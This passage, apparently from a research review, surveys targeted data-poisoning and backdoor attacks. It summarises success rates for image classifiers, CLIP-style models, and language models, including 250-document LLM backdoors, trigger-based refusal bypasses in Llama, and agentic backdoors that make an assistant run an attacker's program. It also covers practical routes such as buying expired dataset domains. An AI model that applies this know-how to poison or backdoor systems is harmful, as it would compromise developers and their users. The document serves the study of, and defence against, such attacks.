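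They then trained the victim model from random weights, a condition under which no earlier clean-label attack on a deep network had worked. They used poisoned photographs of dogs to target ten photographs of birds and trained six victims for each target, which gave 60 results per setting. They did the same with airplanes as targets and frogs as poisons. The attacker knew the training photographs and, in the main tests, the architecture, but not the victim's starting weights or the order of the training data. Apart from a slight shift in the overall colours, the attack changed no colour value by more than 8.

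With 1% of the training set poisoned, or 500 photographs, MetaPoison succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. For a 20-layer network and the dog-bird pair, the rate was 72%. The success rate dropped most steeply as the poisoned share fell from 1% to 0.1%, though some attacks still worked with 0.01%, or five photographs. Feature collision had a success rate of zero on the dog-bird pair at every share tested.

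Huang and colleagues drew the 500 poisons from a set of 5,000 that they had made together, using as many as each test required. To their surprise, 500 drawn from the larger set worked better than 500 made as a separate set. This helps an attacker who posts pictures online and can't control which ones a scraper collects, but it requires making ten times as many poisons as the 1% figure suggests.

Geiping and colleagues matched gradients instead and tested the method under training conditions closer to normal practice. They trained the victim models with data augmentation, in which the software randomly shifts and flips the photographs. Earlier work had used one or two chosen pairs of target and poison class, but they drew ten pairs at random and trained eight new victim models for each.

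With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of up to 16 per colour value, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Against the same network, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and the bullseye objective, which had worked well in fine-tuning, 3.75%. The gap between gradient matching and the bullseye objective was much smaller on a six-layer network with changes of up to 32, where their success rates were 86% and 79%.

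To succeed reliably, the attacker had to prepare for data augmentation. A simple version of the attack succeeded every time when the victim didn't augment its data, but only 32.5% of the time when it did. Applying random shifts and flips while making the poisons raised that rate to 91%.

Results were lower on a benchmark that Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues had proposed the same year. It covers 100 fixed scenarios, again with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, but limits pixel changes to 8. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11, an older design. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time. When the attacker made the poisons on two networks of each type, the rate against VGG11 rose to 35%. The drop from 90% to 45% on ResNet-18 can't be attributed entirely to smaller pixel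 changes, since the targets differed too, but it shows that the share of poisoned data alone is a poor predictor of success.

Poisoning one percent of the data was also much less effective against several targets than against one. Liam Fowl, who co-led the gradient-matching work, reports in his dissertation, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), that dividing 500 poisons among five targets cut the success rate per target from 90% to 32%. With ten targets, the rate was 14%.

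### ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is tiny, so Geiping and colleagues also tested the attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to see whether it would work at a more realistic scale. They used publicly available networks to make the poisons. Fowl lists the shares of training data they poisoned as 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%.

With 0.05% of the photographs poisoned and changes of up to 8, ResNet-18 models trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label in eight of ten trials (80%). The researchers trained only one victim model for each of the ten targets because training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation.

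The attacker controlled a much larger share of one class than of the whole dataset, because all the poisons came from the class whose label the attacker wanted the target to get. Huang and colleagues note that in a dataset with 1,000 classes, an average class makes up only 0.1% of the data. Poisoning 0.05% of the data therefore means altering about half of the photographs in one class, and poisoning 0.1% means altering about all of them. At the 0.05% share, an attacker who wanted an otter labelled "Labrador retriever" would have to alter half of the Labradors in the dataset. That is much harder than "0.05% of ImageNet" suggests, particularly for an outsider who can only post pictures online. By the same measure, 1% of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of one class.

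Geiping and colleagues tested what happens when the victim collects only part of the data. When they discarded a random half of the photographs, clean and poisoned alike, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they discarded 70%, it succeeded in three of five. Because the removal was random, the poisoned share of the class stayed about the same.

The poisons left the networks' general accuracy almost untouched. On CIFAR-10 it fell by about 0.1 percentage points, from roughly 92.2% to 92.1%.

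### A commercial service

Two of the teams also tried their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained classifiers on customers' labelled photographs without revealing the network or the training method. The researchers uploaded the poisoned datasets themselves, so they tested whether the poisons worked on an unknown system, not whether an outsider could get poisoned data into one.

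Huang and colleagues poisoned dog photographs in CIFAR-10 using their own 20-layer network, then uploaded the dataset and had the service train 20 classifiers, two for each of ten target birds. With 250 photographs poisoned, or 0.5% of the total, the success rate was over 15%, though 15% of 20 classifiers is only three.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded most of ImageNet, with 0.1% of it poisoned, and raised the limit on pixel changes to 32. They tested one target, the otter, and had the service train on the data five times. The intended label, "Labrador retriever", was the classifier's first choice in one run, so the attack succeeded once in five tries by the usual definition. The label was also among the top five choices in every run. With 1,000 labels available, that is unlikely to happen by accident, so the poisons had an effect even though the attacker knew nothing about the system.

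### The main results side by side

The third column of the table gives the poisons as a share of the photographs in their own class. "Same design" means the attacker used the victim's architecture but not its weights.

| Experiment | Poisons and share of training set | Share of own class | What the victim trained | What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,801 (0.06%) | 0.1% | Last layer | Victim's network | 100% |
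| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50 of about 50,000 (0.1%) | 1% | All layers of a trained network | Victim's network | About 60% (bird as dog) |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 500 (1%) | 10% | Last layer | 18 substitutes | Near or above 50% for most of 8 networks |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 500 (1%) | 10% | All layers of a trained network | 12 substitutes | Over 60% for same design |
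| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 0.5% | All layers of a trained network | Victim's network | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 10% | Everything, from scratch | Same design | 40–90% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10, changes up to 16 | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 10% | Everything, from scratch | Same design | 90% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10, changes up to 8 | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 10% | Everything, from scratch | Same design | 45% |
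| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | Over 500 of over 1 million (0.05%) | About half | Everything, from scratch | Same design | 80% (8 of 10) |
| Huang and colleagues, AutoML with CIFAR-10 | 250 of 50,000 (0.5%) | 5% | Unknown | A substitute | Over 15% of 20 classifiers |
| Geiping and colleagues, AutoML with ImageNet | About 950 of 950,000 (0.1%) | About all | Unknown | A substitute | 1 of 5 runs |

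## How far does success depend on the target and the training setup?

A success rate of 90% is an average over the targets, networks and training procedures that the researchers happened to choose. Changing one of these can reduce the rate to a few percent. Two groups have argued for this reason that the best-known figures are misleading. One varied the training setup, and the other measured how much success differs between targets.

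### Changing one setting at a time

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several published attacks and then changed the experiments one part at a time. Tom Goldstein, who had also worked on poisoning attacks, was a co-author.

The starting setups followed the original experiments. For feature collision, the victim retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network on data that included 50 poisons. For the convex polytope attack, the victim retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, with five poisons among 500 photographs. In both cases, the attacker had the victim's network. Each rate below comes from 100 trials, so its standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

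| Change to the experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Normalised and augmented data, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Normalised and augmented data, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Colour values changed by at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim pre-trained on different data (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
| Victim with an architecture the attacker didn't have | 4% | 16% |
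| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Most of these changes bring the experiment closer to what a real developer would do. Developers routinely normalise colour values and randomly shift and flip photographs. These steps raised the small network's test accuracy from 74% to over 82% and cut the success of both attacks by more than half.

The evidence that poisoning depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is weaker than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest. They conclude that networks trained with SGD, a simple step-by-step rule, are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With SGD instead of Adam, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 37% to 12% (the paper's text gives the second figure as 19%). But the success rate of feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that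 chance could easily explain.

Many of the supposedly clean poisons were also visibly altered. In one feature-collision poison, made without a hard limit on pixel changes, the cat was unrecognisable. Limiting the change in each colour value to 8 nearly stopped the feature-collision attack but had little effect on the convex polytope attack.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the pairs of classes tested in the original papers were slightly harder to attack than random pairs. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the original pairs and 92% on random ones, while the convex polytope attack succeeded 83% and 88% of the time. They made the comparison because the original papers had tested only one or two pairs, which might have been unusually easy.

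They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%. When the set grew from 500 photographs with five poisons to 50,000 with 500, the success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%. Which attack looks stronger at a 1% share therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

### A common test

Schwarzschild and colleagues also proposed the benchmark of 100 fixed scenarios on which gradient matching scored 45%. It covers both fine-tuning and training from scratch. In the fine-tuning test, the victim retrained the last layer on 2,500 photographs, 25 of them poisoned. When the attacker had the victim's network, bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 33% for convex polytope and 22% for feature collision. All three fell below 10% when the attacker had to use a different architecture.

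With training from scratch and 500 poisons, only gradient matching did better than 3%. It averaged 26% over three architectures, because its 45% on the one the attacker had fell to 25% and 8% on the other two. (Geiping and colleagues had reported 36% rather than 25% for MobileNet-V2.)

The ranking changes again on TinyImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. With 250 poisoned images and training from scratch, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials and gradient matching in 32%. Bullseye polytope almost always failed on CIFAR-10, but here it did at least as well as gradient matching, the best attack on CIFAR-10.

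Even 500 poisons may be more than a real attacker could place, because they make up 10% of one class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class, and exceeded 10 only for "dog".

### How attackers can adapt

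These tests show how fragile particular attacks are, but an attacker who knows about a weakness can prepare for it. Random shifts and flips are the clearest example. Gradient matching worked well again once Geiping and colleagues also applied them while making the poisons.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, found that success depended mostly on whether the attacker and victim made the same choice about augmenting their photographs. Their version of gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time when both used augmentation and 79% when neither did, but 63% when only the victim did and 34% when only the attacker did. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim will use augmentation is therefore safer leaving it out.

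If flipping the target photograph defeats the attack, a new photograph of the same object probably will too. Chen and colleagues confirmed this for gradient matching, where poisons made from a single photograph of a car worked mainly on views close to that one. They then gave the attacker ten photographs of each car from different angles and tested the network on the remaining photographs, about 90 per car. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and colour changes of up to 16, ordinary gradient matching succeeded on 82% of the unseen photographs and their version succeeded on 90%. Networks trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to about 1% of them.

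The usual measure of alignment compares only the directions of the poisons' gradient and the target's gradient. Chen and colleagues multiply it by the squared distance between the two gradients, so the poisons have to match the target's gradient in length as well. Otherwise, a correctly labelled poison may have too short a gradient to change the weights much. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes and 0.5% of the data poisoned, their attack still succeeded on 55% of photographs when the lighting and background also changed.

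On the common test, with poisons made on a single network, their version scored 52% against ResNet-18, compared with 45% for ordinary gradient matching. With poisons made on four networks, the scores were 61% and 55%. Against VGG11, which had been the most resistant architecture, their version reached only 19% with four networks. Making the poisons on several different architectures helps in fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this raised feature collision's success rate against unknown architectures from 7% to 19.5% with 50 poisons among 2,500 training examples, and from 17% to 69% with 250, though 250 is a tenth of the training set.

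The critique therefore holds up well for attackers who know little about the victim, but less well as a claim that ordinary training practice defeats poisoning, because attackers have found ways around several of the obstacles.

### Differences between targets

Even with the training setup fixed, the success of individual attacks can differ a lot from the average. *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; revised and retitled in 2026) targeted the first 100 photographs of planes in the CIFAR-10 test set. It used gradient matching, with 1% of the training set poisoned, to try to get each photograph classified as each of the nine other classes. That made 900 attacks, with eight networks trained for each. The attacker knew the training photographs, the architecture and the training method.

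The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time, or on three networks at most. Luck can't explain this spread, because if every attack had the same 79% chance on every network, only about 15% would succeed on all eight and only about 1% on three or fewer. Most attacks in this experiment were either almost certain to work or much less likely to work than the average suggests.

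The average also depends on the setup. The same method, with the same share of the same dataset poisoned and the same type of network, scored 45% on the common test. The targets differed, and so did the length of training (40 passes through the data here, 200 there), but neither paper separates the two effects.

### Measuring how easy a target is

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which targets would be easy without carrying out any attacks. They reasoned that a photograph which a network finds hard to classify should be easier to poison. Their measure of this is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the fraction of the time that networks classify the photograph correctly while they train on clean data:

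EPA = (correct predictions) ÷ (M × N),

where M is the number of networks and N the number of passes through the data. The software records one prediction after each pass.

Suppose developers train two networks for five passes each. One labels a photograph of a plane correctly after every pass except the first, and the other does so only after passes three and five. The EPA is (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6. Both networks are correct after the last pass, so a test after training would not show that the second had mislabeled the photograph after three of the five passes. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 networks and 40 passes, or 4,000 predictions per photograph.

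They then attacked the 50 photographs with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, the success rate was 47.28% in the high-EPA group and 93.83% in the low-EPA group. For cars, attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a photograph with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on one with 0.6775, and 99% on one with 0.0275. For cats and dogs, which the clean network classified least accurately, the gap was small because nearly all the attacks worked.

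Clean networks almost always misclassify a photograph with an EPA of 0.0275, so it is an odd target for an attack. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of photograph and label, at least one clean network gave the photograph the attacker's label at the end of training. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations from a later comparison, but they don't describe removing them when calculating the 93.83%, so that figure may be somewhat inflated.

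The fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem because it included only targets that all the clean networks classified correctly at the end. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA targets and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

The network's confidence after training is a poor substitute for EPA in predicting whether an attack will succeed. In a test of attacks meant to make the network classify planes as birds, one group of targets had an average EPA of 0.9955 and ended with 99.85% confidence in the correct label, and the attack succeeded on 47% of attempts. A second group had a lower average EPA, 0.9249, and ended with higher confidence, 99.99%, yet the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

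### Measuring the choice of label

EPA has the same value whichever wrong label the attacker wants, but the attack's success rate depends on the label. Planes were misclassified 57% of the time with the hardest label and 74% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that take the label into account.

The poisoning distance δ is the size of the smallest single training step that would change the answer. Start with a network trained on clean data, with weights w, and compute the gradient g of the loss it would have on the target if the attacker's label were correct. Then

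δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the weights w − ηg give the target the attacker's label.

The software doubles η until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval in which the change occurs. This search doesn't require the training data and takes 1.3 seconds for all nine labels, whereas EPA requires training many networks.

The other measure, τ, is a lower bound on the poisoned share. It rests on the balance between clean and poisoned gradients at the end of training, and on a limit to how hard any one poison can pull. A theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turns this into a formula:

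τ = max{ (w_p · g_clean) / W((c − 1)/e), 0 }

Here w_p denotes the weights after the step of size δ, g_clean is the average gradient of the clean data at those weights, and c is the number of classes. W is Lambert's function, where W(x) is the number y that satisfies ye^y = x. With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.10. If w_p · g_clean is 0.0022, then τ is 0.002, so the attacker needs at least 100 poisons among 50,000 photographs to reach those weights.

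τ isn't a minimum for every possible attack, because other model weights might also misclassify the target and need fewer poisoned samples. In practice, it is more useful for ranking attacks than for ruling them out. Average τ values for CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% available to the attacker.

Both δ and τ usually rank the labels correctly by difficulty. For ships, the hardest label had an average δ of 0.119 and a success rate of 67%, while the easiest had 0.085 and 93%. For horses, though, both measures ranked the labels in the wrong order. The differences between labels are also no larger than the variation between photographs, so a prediction for a single target is uncertain.

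### More poisons, and other datasets

Adding poisons only partly made up for a difficult target in a CIFAR-10 test from the 2026 revision, which used ten photographs at each extreme of EPA. Raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on the high-EPA targets only from 64% to 72.5%, while 0.25% was enough for 97.5% success on the low-EPA targets. Some dog photographs that were easy targets at 1% became hard with fewer poisons. At 0.1%, the success rate was 26% for high-EPA dogs and 66% for low-EPA ones.

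The difficulty of a hard target also depends on the network. Against a VGG-13, gradient matching got high-EPA targets classified as birds in 22% of attempts, compared with 78% for mid-EPA targets and 100% for low-EPA targets.

The method fails on TinyImageNet. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues reported that EPA worked there too, based on four high-EPA and four low-EPA photographs. With 0.05% of the data poisoned and one of two labels as the goal, gradient matching succeeded 19% of the time for the high-EPA photographs and 81% for the low-EPA ones. In the 2026 version, the result for the same label is reversed, at 66% for high EPA and 25% for low, and three of the four comparisons between the two groups contradict the prediction. Xu and colleagues now believe that the networks learn too little from 500 photographs per class for their predictions during training to be very informative.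 The large number of labels, 200, may also matter, because a network that is unsure about a photograph is not necessarily close to choosing the one label the attacker wants.

EPA is also much better at identifying extremes than at ranking ordinary targets. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and EPA explained about 26%. A low EPA is therefore a warning sign, at least on CIFAR-10, but a middling value is little help in predicting whether gradient matching will work.

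### Which success rate matters?

Xu and colleagues argue in the revision that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets overstates what an attack can do in the attacker's worst case. Security engineers normally use "worst case" to mean the defender's worst case, which here is the easiest target.

An average success rate over random targets understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among targets. Someone who wants to get any one of a thousand banned pictures past a filter can look for one with a low EPA and pick whichever harmless label is easiest to reach. The measures would help with this search, although Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker could already find easy targets by running trial attacks. Defenders can use the same ranking to decide which inputs to protect first.

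An attacker who needs a particular face or product photograph misclassified cannot switch to an easier target. The 78.94% average is almost useless to them, because the attack may nearly always work on their target or usually fail. Retrying with more poisons may not help much and makes discovery more likely. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) raise a related objection to research on backdoors, that an attack has to stay unnoticed as well as succeed.

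Attacks can still succeed against hard targets, however. Gradient matching worked almost half the time on the 50 plane images that clean networks classified most consistently. The attacker in that experiment had full knowledge of the victim's data and training method, and results on the common test suggest that an attacker who had to guess the architecture would do considerably worse. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of hard targets and unknown architectures separately, so there is no good estimate of how often an attacker would succeed against a prescribed, hard target on an unknown network.

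## Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of poisons?

One percent of the training data is 500 photographs for CIFAR-10 but about 4 million for LAION-400M. A modest-sized language model might be trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one percent of which is 2.6 billion. Few attackers could supply that much, so if poisoning always took one percent, developers could protect themselves just by collecting more data.

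Experiments since 2021 have succeeded with shares between 0.1% and 0.0001%, so a one percent threshold is too vague and far too high for data scraped from the web. A better test is to keep the number of poisons fixed and add clean data. The attack should weaken as the dataset grows if the share matters, but work as well as before if the number matters. In the second case, large datasets would be easier to poison because they offer more places to plant the same few examples.

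### Photographs without labels

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, lowered the poisoned share to 0.1% by attacking unlabeled data. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote most of the later studies of image-text and language models, so much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

In semi-supervised learning, developers label a few photographs and add a large number of unlabelled ones. The network guesses a label for each unlabelled photograph, and once it is confident, it trains on its own guess. To get a frog labelled "ship", the attacker adds the frog to the unlabelled data, together with a series of blends between the frog and a ship that the developers have labelled:

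blend = (1 − α) × ship + α × frog, for values of α from 0 to 1

The network first learns the labelled ship. It then gives the same label to the blend most like that ship, trains on this guess, and repeats the process with the next blend. In one run that Carlini plotted, the target received the label after about 80 passes through the data. The blends have to be close enough together for the label to spread. With 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in anywhere from none to seven of eight attempts, depending only on how the attacker spaced the blends.

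Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. The most accurate training methods were also the easiest to poison, perhaps because they learn more from unlabelled data. These success rates depended on the attacker knowing one labelled photograph. Without it, only about half the attacks succeeded, even with 1% poisoned.

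A share of 0.1% is 50 photographs in CIFAR-10 but about 600 in SVHN, a collection of some 600,000 pictures of house numbers. The attack succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 24 on SVHN. These similar results are consistent with the share mattering, but they are weak evidence because the two datasets contain such different pictures.

### Pictures with captions

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for each caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest.

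Developers don't check millions of captions by hand, so Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired the target image with captions describing something else. These aren't clean-label poisons, since anybody who looked would see that the captions were wrong. Training can match the image to a false caption by changing how the model represents the caption, which wouldn't change the image's classification. Carlini and Terzis therefore gave the image many different captions, so that changing the representation of the one image was easier than changing the representations of all the captions.

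One experiment used Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. With three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the set, the model gave the target image the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. In a different set of 15 million pairs, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. The share was the same and the number was five times as high, yet the success rate halved, so neither the share nor the number predicts the result. However, each rate comes from only 32 models, and chance may explain much of the difference.

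Carlini and Terzis tested the effect of dataset size more directly, using backdoors triggered by a small patch. A fixed set of 300 poisons worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, the attack worked just as well up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million.

When there are so few poisons, filtering discards many clean examples for each poison it could catch. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-text data, removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean collections from a single source, and 20% of a mixture. Even at 5%, a developer with 3 million pairs would lose 150,000 clean ones in a search for three poisons.

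### Buying part of a web dataset

By spending $1,000 instead of $60 on expired domains, Carlini and colleagues could have raised their share of LAION-400M from 0.01% to at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 pictures. The same amount would have bought 0.1% of another collection, COYO-700M, on the day of its release. Some of its domains had already expired by then because its creators had taken nearly a year to assemble it.

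An attacker who buys domains also needs somebody to download the data afterward. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset they studied and recorded who requested the missing pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Their paper is mainly about access, but it also tests what such an attacker could achieve. They picked pictures that had captions already suited to the attack and were hosted on domains they could have bought for 1,000 dollars, then replaced those pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisons, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they changed the classification of the target image 60% of the time in a test covering ten labels. The same number of poisons made a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

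Carlini and Terzis needed three poisons for a similar effect, but they could write the captions, and their dataset was less than a hundredth the size. Also, 1,000 may not be the minimum. The two results therefore can't show whether the number needed grows with the dataset.

The prices are from 2023. Carlini and colleagues report that six datasets have since adopted their recommended integrity checks, which detect whether a picture has changed since the dataset's publisher listed it. Three newer datasets were released without the digital fingerprints these checks need.

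Research on poisoning text data has shifted its focus from Wikipedia to the wider web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection. The study followed text planted on ordinary web pages through crawling and filtering to the trained model, and found that it can get into realistic collections.

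### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

The most thorough test of whether number or share matters used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

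Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that would make the model output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Coherent text is fairly predictable, so its perplexity is low. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor also tended to appear after training on about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size, most consistently in the runs with 500.

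The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share depends on the run:

| Model and training set | Total tokens | Share taken by 250 poisons | One percent would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% | 60 million tokens |
| 600 million parameters, usual text | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 120 million tokens |
| 13 billion parameters, usual text | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2.6 billion tokens |

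The poisoned share of the data in the largest run was about a fortieth of that in the smallest, but the effect was similar. Poisoning one percent of the largest set would have taken more than 6,000 times as much poisoned text, or about 1.5 million documents of the same average length.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had been trained on. The attack needed more poisons when many fell in the same training step, possibly because the model has to adjust its weights over several steps to learn the behaviour.

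### The same test in fine-tuning

The pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already-trained models. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to make it answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons. Ninety poisons are 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.09% of the largest.

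For Llama, they fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisons. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 34 in one of 100,000. The required number does grow, but extremely slowly. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their data too, so it would be unwise to use this one for much larger datasets.

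The number of poisons needed also depends on the training method. For GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate (the step size) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of the correct behaviour brought the attack's success rate below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero for Pythia.

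### Why extra clean data may not weaken a backdoor

A trigger is usually a phrase or pattern that almost never occurs in clean data. Adding a billion ordinary documents therefore adds almost no examples of the correct response to the trigger, so those documents do little to undo the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

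Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits. The poisons were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". The clean data at first contained only the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

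Before the extra pictures were added, every picture of a digit from 0 to 4 in the training set had a patch and the label "7", so the network could learn the label from the digit's shape and ignore the patch. The extra pictures showed the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch was a reliable sign of a "7".

Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models. In one test, 5,000 poisons had no effect alone but produced the attacker's behaviour 72% of the time when mixed with 100,000 clean examples. The clean examples had to resemble the poisons, and unrelated text weakened the effect. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisons. The effect disappeared in the experiment where the researchers removed the trigger.

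### Harder behaviour needs more poison

The 250-document result involved training models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't prove that so few documents could make a leading model steal data, which is a more complex task. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the leading ones.

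Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a more difficult behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into assistants that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the initial training data, so the backdoor had to survive the later training.

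When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was a type of ordinary file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5% of prompts. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, reduced that figure to 1.4% in a single training run.

Those 2,500 documents were short, with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore had very different effects, though part of the difference may come from the later training, which the gibberish test didn't include. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model, so their results can't show whether the number of poisons needed stays constant as the training data grows.

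### Errors without a trigger

Most of the language-model results concern backdoors, but targeted misclassification has to work on an unaltered input. For these attacks, extra clean data may directly counteract the poisons if it includes correctly labelled pictures that resemble the target.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect the share to matter. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly. The conjecture is that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisons, because above that number a random sample of n examples would probably contain at least one poison. If n is 100, the limit is roughly 500 poisons in a dataset of 50,000 and 50,000 in one of 5 million, or 1% in both cases. The limit varies by input, since a rare kind of picture may take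 more examples to learn. Ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisons, because the limit is for the best possible defence.

The share matters in indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the relative rise in a language model's perplexity on clean text was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. The study didn't measure whether an attacker could change one chosen answer.

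*Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer, because it changed a language model's factual answers without a trigger. For example, continued training on false statements made the model replace "puck" with "ball" in one answer. The changes came in sudden steps. When all the training text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens, but that figure doesn't show how much clean text would prevent the shift.

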